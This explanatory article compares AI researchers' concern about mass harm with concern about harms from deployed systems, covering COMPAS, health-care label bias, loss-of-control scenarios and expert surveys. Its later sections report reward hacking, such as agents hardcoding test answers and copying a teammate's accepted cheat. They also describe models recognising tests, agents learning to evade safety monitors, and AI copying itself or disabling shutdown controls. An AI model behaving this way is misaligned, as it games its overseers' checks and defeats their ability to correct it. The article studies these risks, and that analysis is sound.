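# How AI researchers' concern about mass harm from AI has changed, and how it differs from concern about harms of deployed systems

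## The two kinds of concern and who counts as an AI researcher

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) warn about two broad kinds of harm. Deployed-system harm is damage to identifiable people or groups from a particular AI system already in use, such as a hiring tool that gives women lower scores. Mass harm is death, injury or lasting disempowerment of very large numbers of people, up to human extinction. Most of the argument about mass harm concerns loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them.

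Evidence of harm from deployed systems comes largely from records, such as arrests or rejected applications, that anyone with access can count. Evidence about mass harm comes from arguments, laboratory experiments and the judgement of people who know the technology, so AI researchers' opinions carry unusual weight. It is therefore worth knowing whether their concern about mass harm has grown, in which groups and by how much. People who disagree about this often mean different things by "concern" and by "AI researcher".

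### A deployed-system harm: the COMPAS score

Many American courts use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. One of the most popular programs is COMPAS, from the company Northpointe. Defendants answer a questionnaire when the jail books them, and the software returns a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 means low risk. Broward County in Florida used the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

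*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in 2016 by the American investigative newsroom ProPublica, compares the county's scores with what the defendants did over the next two years. It treats any score above low as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest as reoffending. The study became famous for its false-positive rates, meaning the share of people who did not reoffend but whom the software had marked as higher risk. Of 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, 805 (44.85%) had a higher-risk score, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23.45%). The opposite error favoured white defendants, since 47.72% of white reoffenders had a low score, compared with 27.99% of Black reoffenders.

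If ProPublica was right, this was a fairness failure, a deployed-system harm in which a system treats groups of people unequally without good reason. The criminal-justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp replied in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown COMPAS to be biased. On a rival measure, the share of defendants rated higher-risk who went on to reoffend, the score performed about equally well for Black (63%) and white (59%) defendants. Because more of the Black defendants in the data had a new arrest (51% against 39%), an imperfect score that is equally reliable on the rival measure will generally make errors at unequal rates, so choosing between that measure and error rates is partly a choice of values.

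Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found a processing error that had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but had little effect on the false-positive rates. Everyone in this dispute used the same few thousand files about one product, and others could look up the outcomes.

### A mass harm: how people could lose control

No such files exist for mass harm through loss of control, which has not happened. Researchers describe it through scenarios instead. A typical one runs like this:

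1. A company delegates work to AI systems because they do it faster. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company adopted as of May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits.
2. Checking falls behind. People cannot review code as fast as AI systems produce it, so the company gives part of the reviewing to AI as well. Anthropic reports both the bottleneck and the automated reviewer.
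3. AI systems begin to design and train their successors. Some have a flaw called misalignment, a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what developers or users intend. Rare cases in today's models could then compound from one generation to the next, "growing more frequent but less understood", in Anthropic's words.
4. Tests stop giving a true picture. Leading models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, write Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts. A model that behaves well only under test would pass.
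5. People notice the problem and try to intervene, but by now the system has access to computing power and infrastructure, and it can copy itself or disable the controls. Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, adds a political obstacle. As Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reported from his lectures in Toronto, such a system could recruit human allies, and the public might be unable to tell a government reining in AI from a government abusing it.

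The delegated coding and the overloaded reviewers are facts about one company in 2026, while the successors and the failed shutdown are conjecture. According to Bengio and colleagues, losing control would require that AI systems have the capabilities to undermine control, that they have a propensity to use them that way, and that people deploy them where they can do damage. Some experts find outcomes as extreme as extinction plausible under these conditions. Others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

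The experimental evidence on loss of control is not yet conclusive. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of relevant behaviour, such as deception and resistance to shutdown, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". This is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of how likely loss of control is. It covers only models released up to mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

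Loss of control comes in degrees. An AI agent that deletes a database before someone switches it off is out of control only briefly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the term "loss of control" for cases with no clear path back to human control. Uuk and colleagues distinguish an active form of loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent oversight, from a passive form, in which people under competitive pressure hand over important decisions until those decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee.

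### Misuse, existential risk and recursive self-improvement

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, for example in cyberattacks or weapons. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that the system may work exactly as designed, and the harm comes from the person using it. Misuse can produce either kind of harm. A faked intimate image hurts one identifiable victim, while a pathogen engineered with AI help could kill millions.

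Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe disempowerment of humanity, so it is narrower than mass harm. On the scale that Grey and Segerie use, a catastrophe affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, but humanity can eventually recover from it, which it cannot do after an existential disaster. A researcher can therefore consistently assign a high probability to an AI catastrophe and a low one to extinction.

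The bleakest well-known argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI will not stop at human ability, that AI far beyond that level will very likely pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong goals, and that building such a system would be lethal. They conclude that extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds it with methods like today's. The conclusion depends on every step, so someone who thinks capabilities will level off would reject the argument at the start, and someone who trusts monitoring would reject a step near the end.

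Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, writing that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" (quoted in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026), and called the result an intelligence explosion. It is relevant to mass harm mainly because AI capabilities could advance faster than both safety research and society's ability to respond.

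Some researchers define recursive self-improvement more strictly than others. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the term to any process in which AI speeds up its own development and the improved AI then speeds it up further. Anthropic uses it for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and wrote in mid-2026 that this had not yet happened. The test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is whether the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next, which a growing AI share of the work does not prove. People who agree on the facts about AI coding can therefore still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

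### How the two research communities formed

Concern about controlling AI is about as old as computing. Bengio and colleagues trace it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes how, decades later, the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed this concern into an argument that AI could cause human extinction, and how the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned parts of it into a technical research programme. AI ethics grew out of other fields, including applied ethics and the social study of science and technology, and its researchers studied who is harmed by systems in use. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), both fields became more established from the mid-2010s, as organisations put AI into practice. Two conferences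 for ethics researchers began in 2018, one on fairness, accountability and transparency (FAccT) and one on AI, ethics and society (AIES).

AI safety and AI ethics researchers have worked largely separately. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), a language model classified 3,555 papers from both fields and placed 95.4% of them in a category for work that does not engage with the tensions between the two. Official bodies have started to make a similar division. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias and privacy, but the 2026 edition left them to other assessments, such as that of a United Nations panel.

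### Three populations of researchers

Claims about what "AI researchers" believe are usually based on one of three groups. Published researchers have papers at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, and most surveys sample this group. Frontier company staff work for the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Safety specialists work mainly on reducing severe risks from advanced AI. The groups overlap. For example, Kasirzadeh holds posts at Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind, and Christiano led safety research at OpenAI before founding a nonprofit.

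These populations can hold quite different views. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Those at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to AI that automates AI research, while academics more often saw fundamental obstacles. Company staff said they discussed the subject regularly and that their leaders encouraged it. One academic said that anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

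Some of the difference probably comes from who joins which group. Interviewees told Field and colleagues that firm believers in advanced AI tend to leave universities for companies, and sceptics among them added that companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate. If so, the opinions that surveys measure also affect which group people belong to. The interviews may also suffer from selection bias, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and they may differ from the group they are taken to represent.

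A survey that takes its names from conference programmes will also reach only some AI safety specialists. The field has no peer-reviewed conference entirely its own, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to collect much of its literature from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

A change in the mix of respondents can look like a change of mind. As an invented example, suppose that safety specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 40% on average, and everyone else puts it at 5%. If specialists make up a tenth of a survey's respondents, the average is 8.5%. If they make up three tenths in the next round, the average rises to 15.5%, although nobody has changed their estimate. Anyone claiming that "AI researchers" have grown more worried therefore has to specify which population they mean and keep it the same over time.

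### Four things that "concern" can mean

Researchers can express concern as a probability, but the figure means little without an event, a period and a condition. In November 2026 Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of AI systems taking over or disempowering humanity within a year was closer to 10% than 1%. Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that Christiano told a Toronto audience the same month that a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip". The two estimates are compatible because the second covers a longer period and is conditional on development at full speed.

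Concern can also mean how highly someone ranks a risk relative to others. Of the 25 people whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 20 placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. A ranking does not show how probable someone thinks a risk is. One researcher may rank extinction first because so much is at stake, yet give it a probability of 2%, while another may give it 10% but rank biased software first.

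Concern about harm is also different from support for a particular policy, and people who share the worry often disagree about the remedy. Gibbs reported that Christiano wants developers to stop training bigger models until better safeguards exist. The interviewees in Field and colleagues were split over "red lines", fixed limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments, though almost all of them favoured more transparency. Anthropic thinks that slowing development would probably be good if it worked, but fears that a badly designed slowdown would let the least cautious developers catch up.

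Finally, people can express concern through public acts, such as signing a statement or resigning. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Such acts can involve personal sacrifice, which makes them harder to dismiss than questionnaire answers, but they are also harder to interpret. The signatories asked the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, and someone who puts the danger at 1% could sign as readily as someone who puts it at 50%. The count also doesn't show how many colleagues read the statement and declined to sign.

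### Median and mean

Surveys that ask for probabilities usually report a median, a mean or both. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. Suppose seven researchers estimate the percentage chance of an AI catastrophe, as in the first row below. Five answer 10% or less, but the two high answers raise the mean to four times the median.

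| Invented answers (%) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2, 5, 10, 50, 70 | 5 | 20 |
| 1, 2, 2, 5, 10, 70, 85 | 5 | 25 |
| 1, 2, 2, 10, 10, 50, 70 | 10 | 20.7 |

In the second row, the two most worried people have become more worried, which raises the mean by five points and leaves the median unchanged. In the third row, only the middle person's answer has changed, from 5% to 10%, which doubles the median but barely changes the mean. Someone could report rising concern by citing the mean for the second row or the median for the third, even though most of the seven people would have given the same answer as before in both cases.

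## Arguments over where the line between the two falls

For years, researchers divided concerns about AI by time. They called bias, privacy and self-driving car accidents "near-term" issues, and the dangers of AI with superhuman abilities "long-term" ones. Seth Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, described a field split between "presentists", who called for attention to near-term issues, and "futurists", who called for attention to long-term ones.

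In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh called this divide a mistake. They argued that policies and collaborations developed for today's problems could shape how people handle later ones, and that people working on today's problems could use the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning. This is a good reason for the camps to read each other's work, but it doesn't show that they worry about the same thing, since two problems can affect each other and still be different.

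### Problems with "near-term" and "long-term"

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, made a more basic criticism, which is that the labels merge four separate questions:

- Capabilities: does the problem come from today's AI or from much more advanced systems?
- Impacts: do the effects on society come immediately or far in the future?
- Certainty: is the problem well understood or speculative?
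- Extremity: how large could the harm be?

Each of these is a matter of degree, and the answers can conflict. In a 2017 career guide, the policy researcher Miles Brundage switched between them, defining near-term issues by timing, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced. Lasting effects of today's AI fit neither definition well. For example, algorithms already in use could entrench inequality for generations, and applications that rely on large amounts of data could permanently change what people expect to keep private. Prunkl and Whittlestone feared that researchers were neglecting such questions because neither camp considered them its own.

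The labels also led people to misunderstand what they disagreed about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed Nick Bostrom's warning about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on such AI arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem at that time.

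The labels have become less accurate since then. Brundage's guide would have classed an AI takeover as a long-term issue, but Paul Christiano now thinks one could happen within a year.

### Five cases

For writers on existential risk, the decisive question is whether people can recover from a harm. The table applies this question and the other four to a range of cases. The entries are rough judgements, and specialists would dispute some of them.

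| Case | When the harm comes | How many it affects | Can people reverse it? | Evidence | AI needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Now | The applicants it scores | Largely, by withdrawing the tool and compensating applicants | Application records | Simple |
| Mass disinformation | Now, with effects that build over years | Millions | Partly, since trust returns slowly | Records of campaigns, but dispute over their wider effects | Today's |
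| AI-assisted biological attack | Possibly soon | Up to millions or more | Not the deaths, though society would probably recover | Tests of models and expert judgement | Today's or somewhat better, plus a human attacker |
| Concentration of power | Gradually | Whole countries, possibly everyone | Less and less as it advances | Measurable early signs, conjecture about the end point | Today's at first, better later |
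| Loss of control | Disputed, from within a year to never | Potentially everyone | No, in the strict sense | Arguments and laboratory experiments | Probably better than today's |

The hiring tool and loss of control differ in every column, so they are convenient examples. The other three cases combine features of both kinds of concern, each in a different way.

Disinformation comes from systems already in use, but many of its victims are hard to identify. When fake videos deceive voters, people who never saw one can still suffer under the government those voters elect. Grey and Segerie treat disinformation as a local harm when a campaign manipulates particular people, and as a possible catastrophe when sustained campaigns make collective decisions impossible.

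A biological attack could meet both definitions. It would be a mass harm because of the number of deaths, and a deployed-system harm if the attacker had relied on a commercial model. The model would have followed its user's instructions, so some of the remedies, such as refusing dangerous requests, are ordinary product safeguards.

Concentration of power would be a mass harm even if people kept control of AI, because only a few people would control it and everyone else could lose power permanently. It need not involve a malfunction or even a crime. Grey and Segerie class it as a systemic risk, meaning one that emerges from how societies adopt AI even if no single system behaves badly.

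One event can be both a deployed-system harm and a mass harm, because the first term describes where damage comes from and the second describes its size. Other classifications of AI risk have a similar problem. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which did not fit cleanly into any single category.

### Could many small harms add up to a catastrophe?

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), challenges the line more directly. On the usual view, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, an existential catastrophe would be an abrupt, large-scale event. The standard example is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It kills people because they might switch it off and because it can use their atoms, and its goal gives it no reason to spare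 them.

The accumulative hypothesis is that a series of smaller disruptions could gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040. Fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance is routine, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs. None of this threatens humanity's survival by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust official information start to riot, governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

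If such a path is realistic, people who work against disinformation or intrusive surveillance are also reducing existential risk, even if they don't see it that way. Kasirzadeh concludes that a strict separation of social and existential risks is "epistemically unsound". The claim covers only harms that could weaken whole societies, and Kasirzadeh grants that not all social risks have existential implications. A biased hiring tool at one company, for example, would still count only as a social risk.

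The idea of a slow catastrophe is older than Kasirzadeh's argument. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) traces it to a 2002 paper in which Bostrom listed the erosion of humanity's potential or core values among existential risks. Kasirzadeh adds an account of how harms that AI ethics researchers already study could lead to such a catastrophe.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity survived. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. Interconnection explains how a crisis could spread but not why survivors could never rebuild, and the world did recover from the pandemic's disruption. Grey and Segerie, citing earlier work, describe a permanent collapse of civilisation as possible but extremely improbable. Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker claim, that accumulated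 harms lead to a catastrophe from which humanity eventually recovers, and the argument supports that claim better.

Another objection is that nobody can track or predict so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring and computer simulation, but leaves both to later work, along with defining the thresholds at which society would become dangerously fragile. Until that work is done, it will be hard to say what evidence would count against the hypothesis.

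In *AI Survival Stories: Responses to Critics*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that how fast a risk builds up and how badly it ends are separate questions. AI systems might accumulate power slowly and then suddenly wipe out humanity, while a sudden nuclear escalation might leave survivors living at subsistence level. Kasirzadeh's own accumulative scenario ends with a sudden trigger. The decisive and accumulative hypotheses therefore differ mainly in whether one powerful system causes the catastrophe or it takes many systems whose effects interact.

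This difference matters for regulation. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk to the build-up to a financial crisis. For decades banks held less and less cash in reserve, but the system withstood shocks because a bank in trouble could borrow from others, so no early failure prompted stricter rules. Regulators who judge AI deployments one at a time can also miss a risk that is building up. Suppose that each of 100 deployments has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. A regulator who rejects anything above 1% would approve them all, although the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The total is higher if the deployments also weaken society's defences against each other's failures.

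Cappelen and colleagues agree that politics works this way, but reply that an ideal regulator would notice when the total passed the limit, and would also take into account that each year of adoption makes AI harder to remove. So the disagreement is mostly about how far real regulators fall short of ideal ones.

Accumulative harm can also occur on a much smaller scale. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of someone who repeatedly asks an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. The harm can build up without any single answer breaking a rule, so a check on individual answers could miss it. Harms from deployed systems can therefore be as hard to prove as some mass harms.

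### A possible shared cause

Some fairness failures and some loss-of-control scenarios may have the same cause. People often cannot give a computer the goal they care about, so they give it a proxy, something measurable that usually correlates with the goal. The system then does well on the proxy but badly on the goal.

One of the best-documented examples comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because places are expensive, they use software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. It was meant to identify patients with the greatest health needs,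 but its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 in a year and white patients $4,995. But the score failed as a guide to need, because at the 97th percentile, the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

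The two results are compatible because Black patients received less care for the same illnesses. Among patients with equal numbers of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. A model that predicts cost accurately will tend to rank a Black patient below an equally sick white patient, even if, like this one, it does not use race as an input. More accurate cost predictions would not have solved the problem. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick, which raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* treats the product as a well-known case of "label bias", in which the quantity a model learns to predict differs systematically from the one that matters.

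The corresponding problem in AI agents is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by exploiting flaws in how people measure success. Developers often reward a coding agent when its program passes automatic tests, which the agent can achieve by writing the expected answers into the program without solving the problem. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

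*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the shared-cause argument in general terms, describing reward hacking as "a structural consequence of optimizing proxy objectives with capable models". The researchers rewrote a set of older safety tests as text and found that leading models, without any training on the tasks, systematically scored well on the visible reward while doing worse on a hidden safety objective.

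However, the rates in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports a rate of 0.6% on the same test for DeepSeek-V3, the model that developers trained further on rewards to make R1-Zero. That fits the idea that optimising a proxy causes cheating, but it is one comparison within one model family, and *EvalSafetyGap* warns that such figures depend on the task and set-up. In December 2026, Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) described a report that found the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, which suggests that developers can reduce reward hacking even if it is structural.

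Kevin Baum's *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) explains how the problem could weaken human control. Developers might reward an agent for completing a mission and penalise it when a monitor detects a safety violation. The agent then gains from breaking the rules whenever the extra reward exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection.

In an example with invented numbers, an agent averages 6 points when it follows the rules and 9.5, before penalties, when it breaks them. If the monitor catches one violation in ten and deducts 20 points, the expected penalty is 2, so breaking the rules still earns 7.5. Doubling the penalty to 40 points lowers this to 5.5, which makes following the rules the better choice. But if the agent then learns to halve its chance of detection, breaking the rules earns 7.5 again. In Baum's analysis, further training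 can therefore make an agent less safe, because it rewards evading the monitor.

### Where the analogy fails

People chose the wrong thing for the health-care software to predict, and it predicted that thing well. The software only made predictions. It could not search for loopholes, and it had no information about who would check its work. A language model can have that information, and an agent can find ways of scoring well that nobody had thought of. In the coding experiments of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), visible reward hacking appeared only in models that, when researchers probed them, could also predict to a measurable degree what the evaluator would accept.

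The remedies differ for the same reason. After seeing the results, the health-care software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried having the software predict a combination of health and cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The software could not hide its bias in response to the correction. Correcting an agent is less reliable if, as Baum argues, training can teach it to respect rules only in situations that look like safety training. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. Detected cheating has fallen to low rates in the newest models, which is encouraging, but they may be hiding it better rather than cheating less.

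Obermeyer and colleagues could also check the proxy against the hospital's diagnoses and laboratory results, which were closer to the real goal. There may be no comparable check for an AI system whose work is too advanced for people to assess.

Linking reward hacking to loss of control also requires an argument. An agent that fakes a test result has shown that it can pursue the wrong goal, but not that it tends to seek power or resist correction. The usual argument is instrumental convergence, which holds that gaining resources and avoiding shutdown are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal would probably pursue them too. Philosophers still dispute how much this proves. Cappelen and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, cite work by J. Dmitri Gallow showing that some traditional versions of the argument may fail without assumptions about the AI's goals.

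Finally, the shared cause explains only some of the harms in each category. An employer who deliberately sets software to reject older applicants gets the intended result, as does a terrorist whose AI model helps design a pathogen. The dispute over the COMPAS risk score was partly about which definition of fairness to use, and a better proxy would not have settled it. The argument is a good reason for researchers who study proxies in the two fields to share methods, but it doesn't make the two concerns the same.

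### Reasons to keep the two apart

A biased system harms particular people, often from groups that were already worse off, who have a claim to redress now, while a mass harm could affect everyone. Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. People who accept the same facts about AI can still disagree about which matters more, and treating the two concerns as one would hide that disagreement. Prunkl and Whittlestone note that someone who believes in helping the worst-off first will probably work on fairness, whatever the odds of a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh adds that prominent writers on existential risk often subscribe to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future, or to related philosophies that some ethics researchers find objectionable or irrelevant.

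The two kinds of harm also call for different remedies. An employer can withdraw a hiring tool and compensate the applicants it rejected, but nobody could reverse or compensate for human extinction. Even Kasirzadeh, who wants a unified approach to risk, proposes international controls modelled on nuclear non-proliferation for decisive risks, but a network of sector-specific monitoring bodies for accumulative ones.

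A possible reply is that most AI dangers depend on familiar human failings, so society could deal with both concerns by addressing those failings. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds this argument right about many serious risks. It is less clear that every existential risk from AI depends on human failings, and finding out which failings matter may require studying doomsday scenarios.

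The two kinds of work also require different knowledge. The researchers who found the flaw in the health-care software had to understand insurance claims, chronic illness and unequal access to treatment. Someone who tests whether an AI agent is evading its monitor needs to know about machine learning and computer security. Expertise in one area is weak evidence of good judgement about the other. The two groups can still cooperate on policy without merging their concerns. *Bridging the gap* proposes an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal term for people supporting the same measure for different reasons. Fairness researchers and safety specialists might both want outside audits of AI companies, for instance, while disagreeing about what the auditors should worry about most.

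The two concerns differ most in their standards of proof. A regulator who suspects that a hiring tool is biased can ask for its records and collect more evidence if they are inconclusive, although some applicants may suffer in the meantime. Equally direct proof of an irreversible mass harm would come only after it had happened, so it can be reasonable to act on weaker evidence. On a simple calculation, a 1% chance of an event that would kill eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

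The same calculation gives 80,000 expected deaths for a one in 100,000 chance, which is too small for anyone to estimate reliably. Multiplying by an enormous loss can make almost any scenario look urgent, even a fanciful one. The AI researcher Andrew Ng made a related complaint in 2015, when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has landed there. His comparison is much weaker now that researchers can study reward hacking and evasion in existing models. But anyone who accepts a lower standard of proof for mass harm still needs a way to reject bad arguments, such as asking which steps of a scenario researchers have observed and which they have only imagined.

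## Repeated surveys of published researchers since 2016

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the closest thing to a record of how published researchers' concern has changed, which requires asking similar groups the same question more than once. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has led the survey since 2016, and results are public for three waves, from 2016, 2022 and 2023.

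In all three waves, the median researcher put a 5% chance on advanced AI having an "extremely bad" long-run effect on humanity, but the share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% to 70%. Almost all of that rise came between 2016 and 2022. The forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year.

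### How the surveys work

Grace's team writes individually to everyone who has recently published at certain leading venues and whose contact details it can find, rather than picking experts by reputation. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that the 2023 wave added three more conferences and a journal, which raised the number of respondents from 738 to 2,778.

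In the 2023 invitation, the team described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to accept. The team also paid respondents, typically $50 for about 15 minutes, and sent many reminders. These details come from AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace answers critics of the method.

To keep the survey short, the team showed most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. Because the selection was random, the people who saw a question should resemble those who didn't. The team also worded some questions in several ways and gave each version to a different random group, which shows how much the answers depend on the wording.

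All respondents received a question about the overall effect of "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They had to assume that such AI will exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, ranging from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Their answers are therefore conditional on AI far beyond today's and have no time limit.

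| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Chance of an "extremely bad" effect, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of an "extremely bad" effect, mean | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving "extremely bad" at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Chance of an "extremely good" effect, median | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Share wanting more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |
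| Year when high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance of existing | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

Two cells for 2016 are blank because Grace and colleagues compare those figures only for 2022 and 2023.

### Estimates of catastrophe did not rise

The median stayed at 5% between 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad effect at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can stay the same while many individual answers change. If slightly more than half of respondents had answered 10% or higher in 2022, the median that year would have been 10%.

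On these measures, published researchers became less worried about catastrophe during a period when OpenAI launched ChatGPT and two letters about the dangers of AI received wide publicity. The fall of 10 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, because with samples of this size the sampling error on the difference between the two shares is about 4.5 points either way.

Changes in who answered could explain part of the fall from 2022 to 2023. The 2023 survey covered more venues, although Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new venues and the original two had similar opinions. A larger share of respondents also answered this question, 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023 compared with 559 of 738 in 2022. If less worried people were more likely to leave the 2022 survey early, that year's figures are too high. But some of the fall is probably real, because these missing answers could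 explain all of it only if no more than about 7% of the people who didn't answer would have given a probability of 10% or more, compared with 48% of those who did answer.

Another team's survey gives further reason for caution about small changes. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues put a similar question to researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 of the 2,652 they contacted took part. Grace and colleagues report that the median probability given for an extremely bad effect was 2%. Adding that result to the series gives medians of 5%, 2%, 5% and 5%. Either concern fell and then recovered, or differences between two surveys of much the same population can move the median by three percentage points. The apparent trend also depends on the starting year, since the median more than doubled between 2019 and 2022 but was the same in 2022 as in 2016.

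### Support for safety research rose and optimism fell

The clearest increase is in support for safety research. The share of respondents who said society should prioritise it "more" or "much more" than it currently does rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022. Fewer people answered this question (167 in 2016 and 263 in 2022) than the one about long-run effects, but the rise is about twice what sampling error could produce. The further two-point rise in 2023 is well within sampling error.

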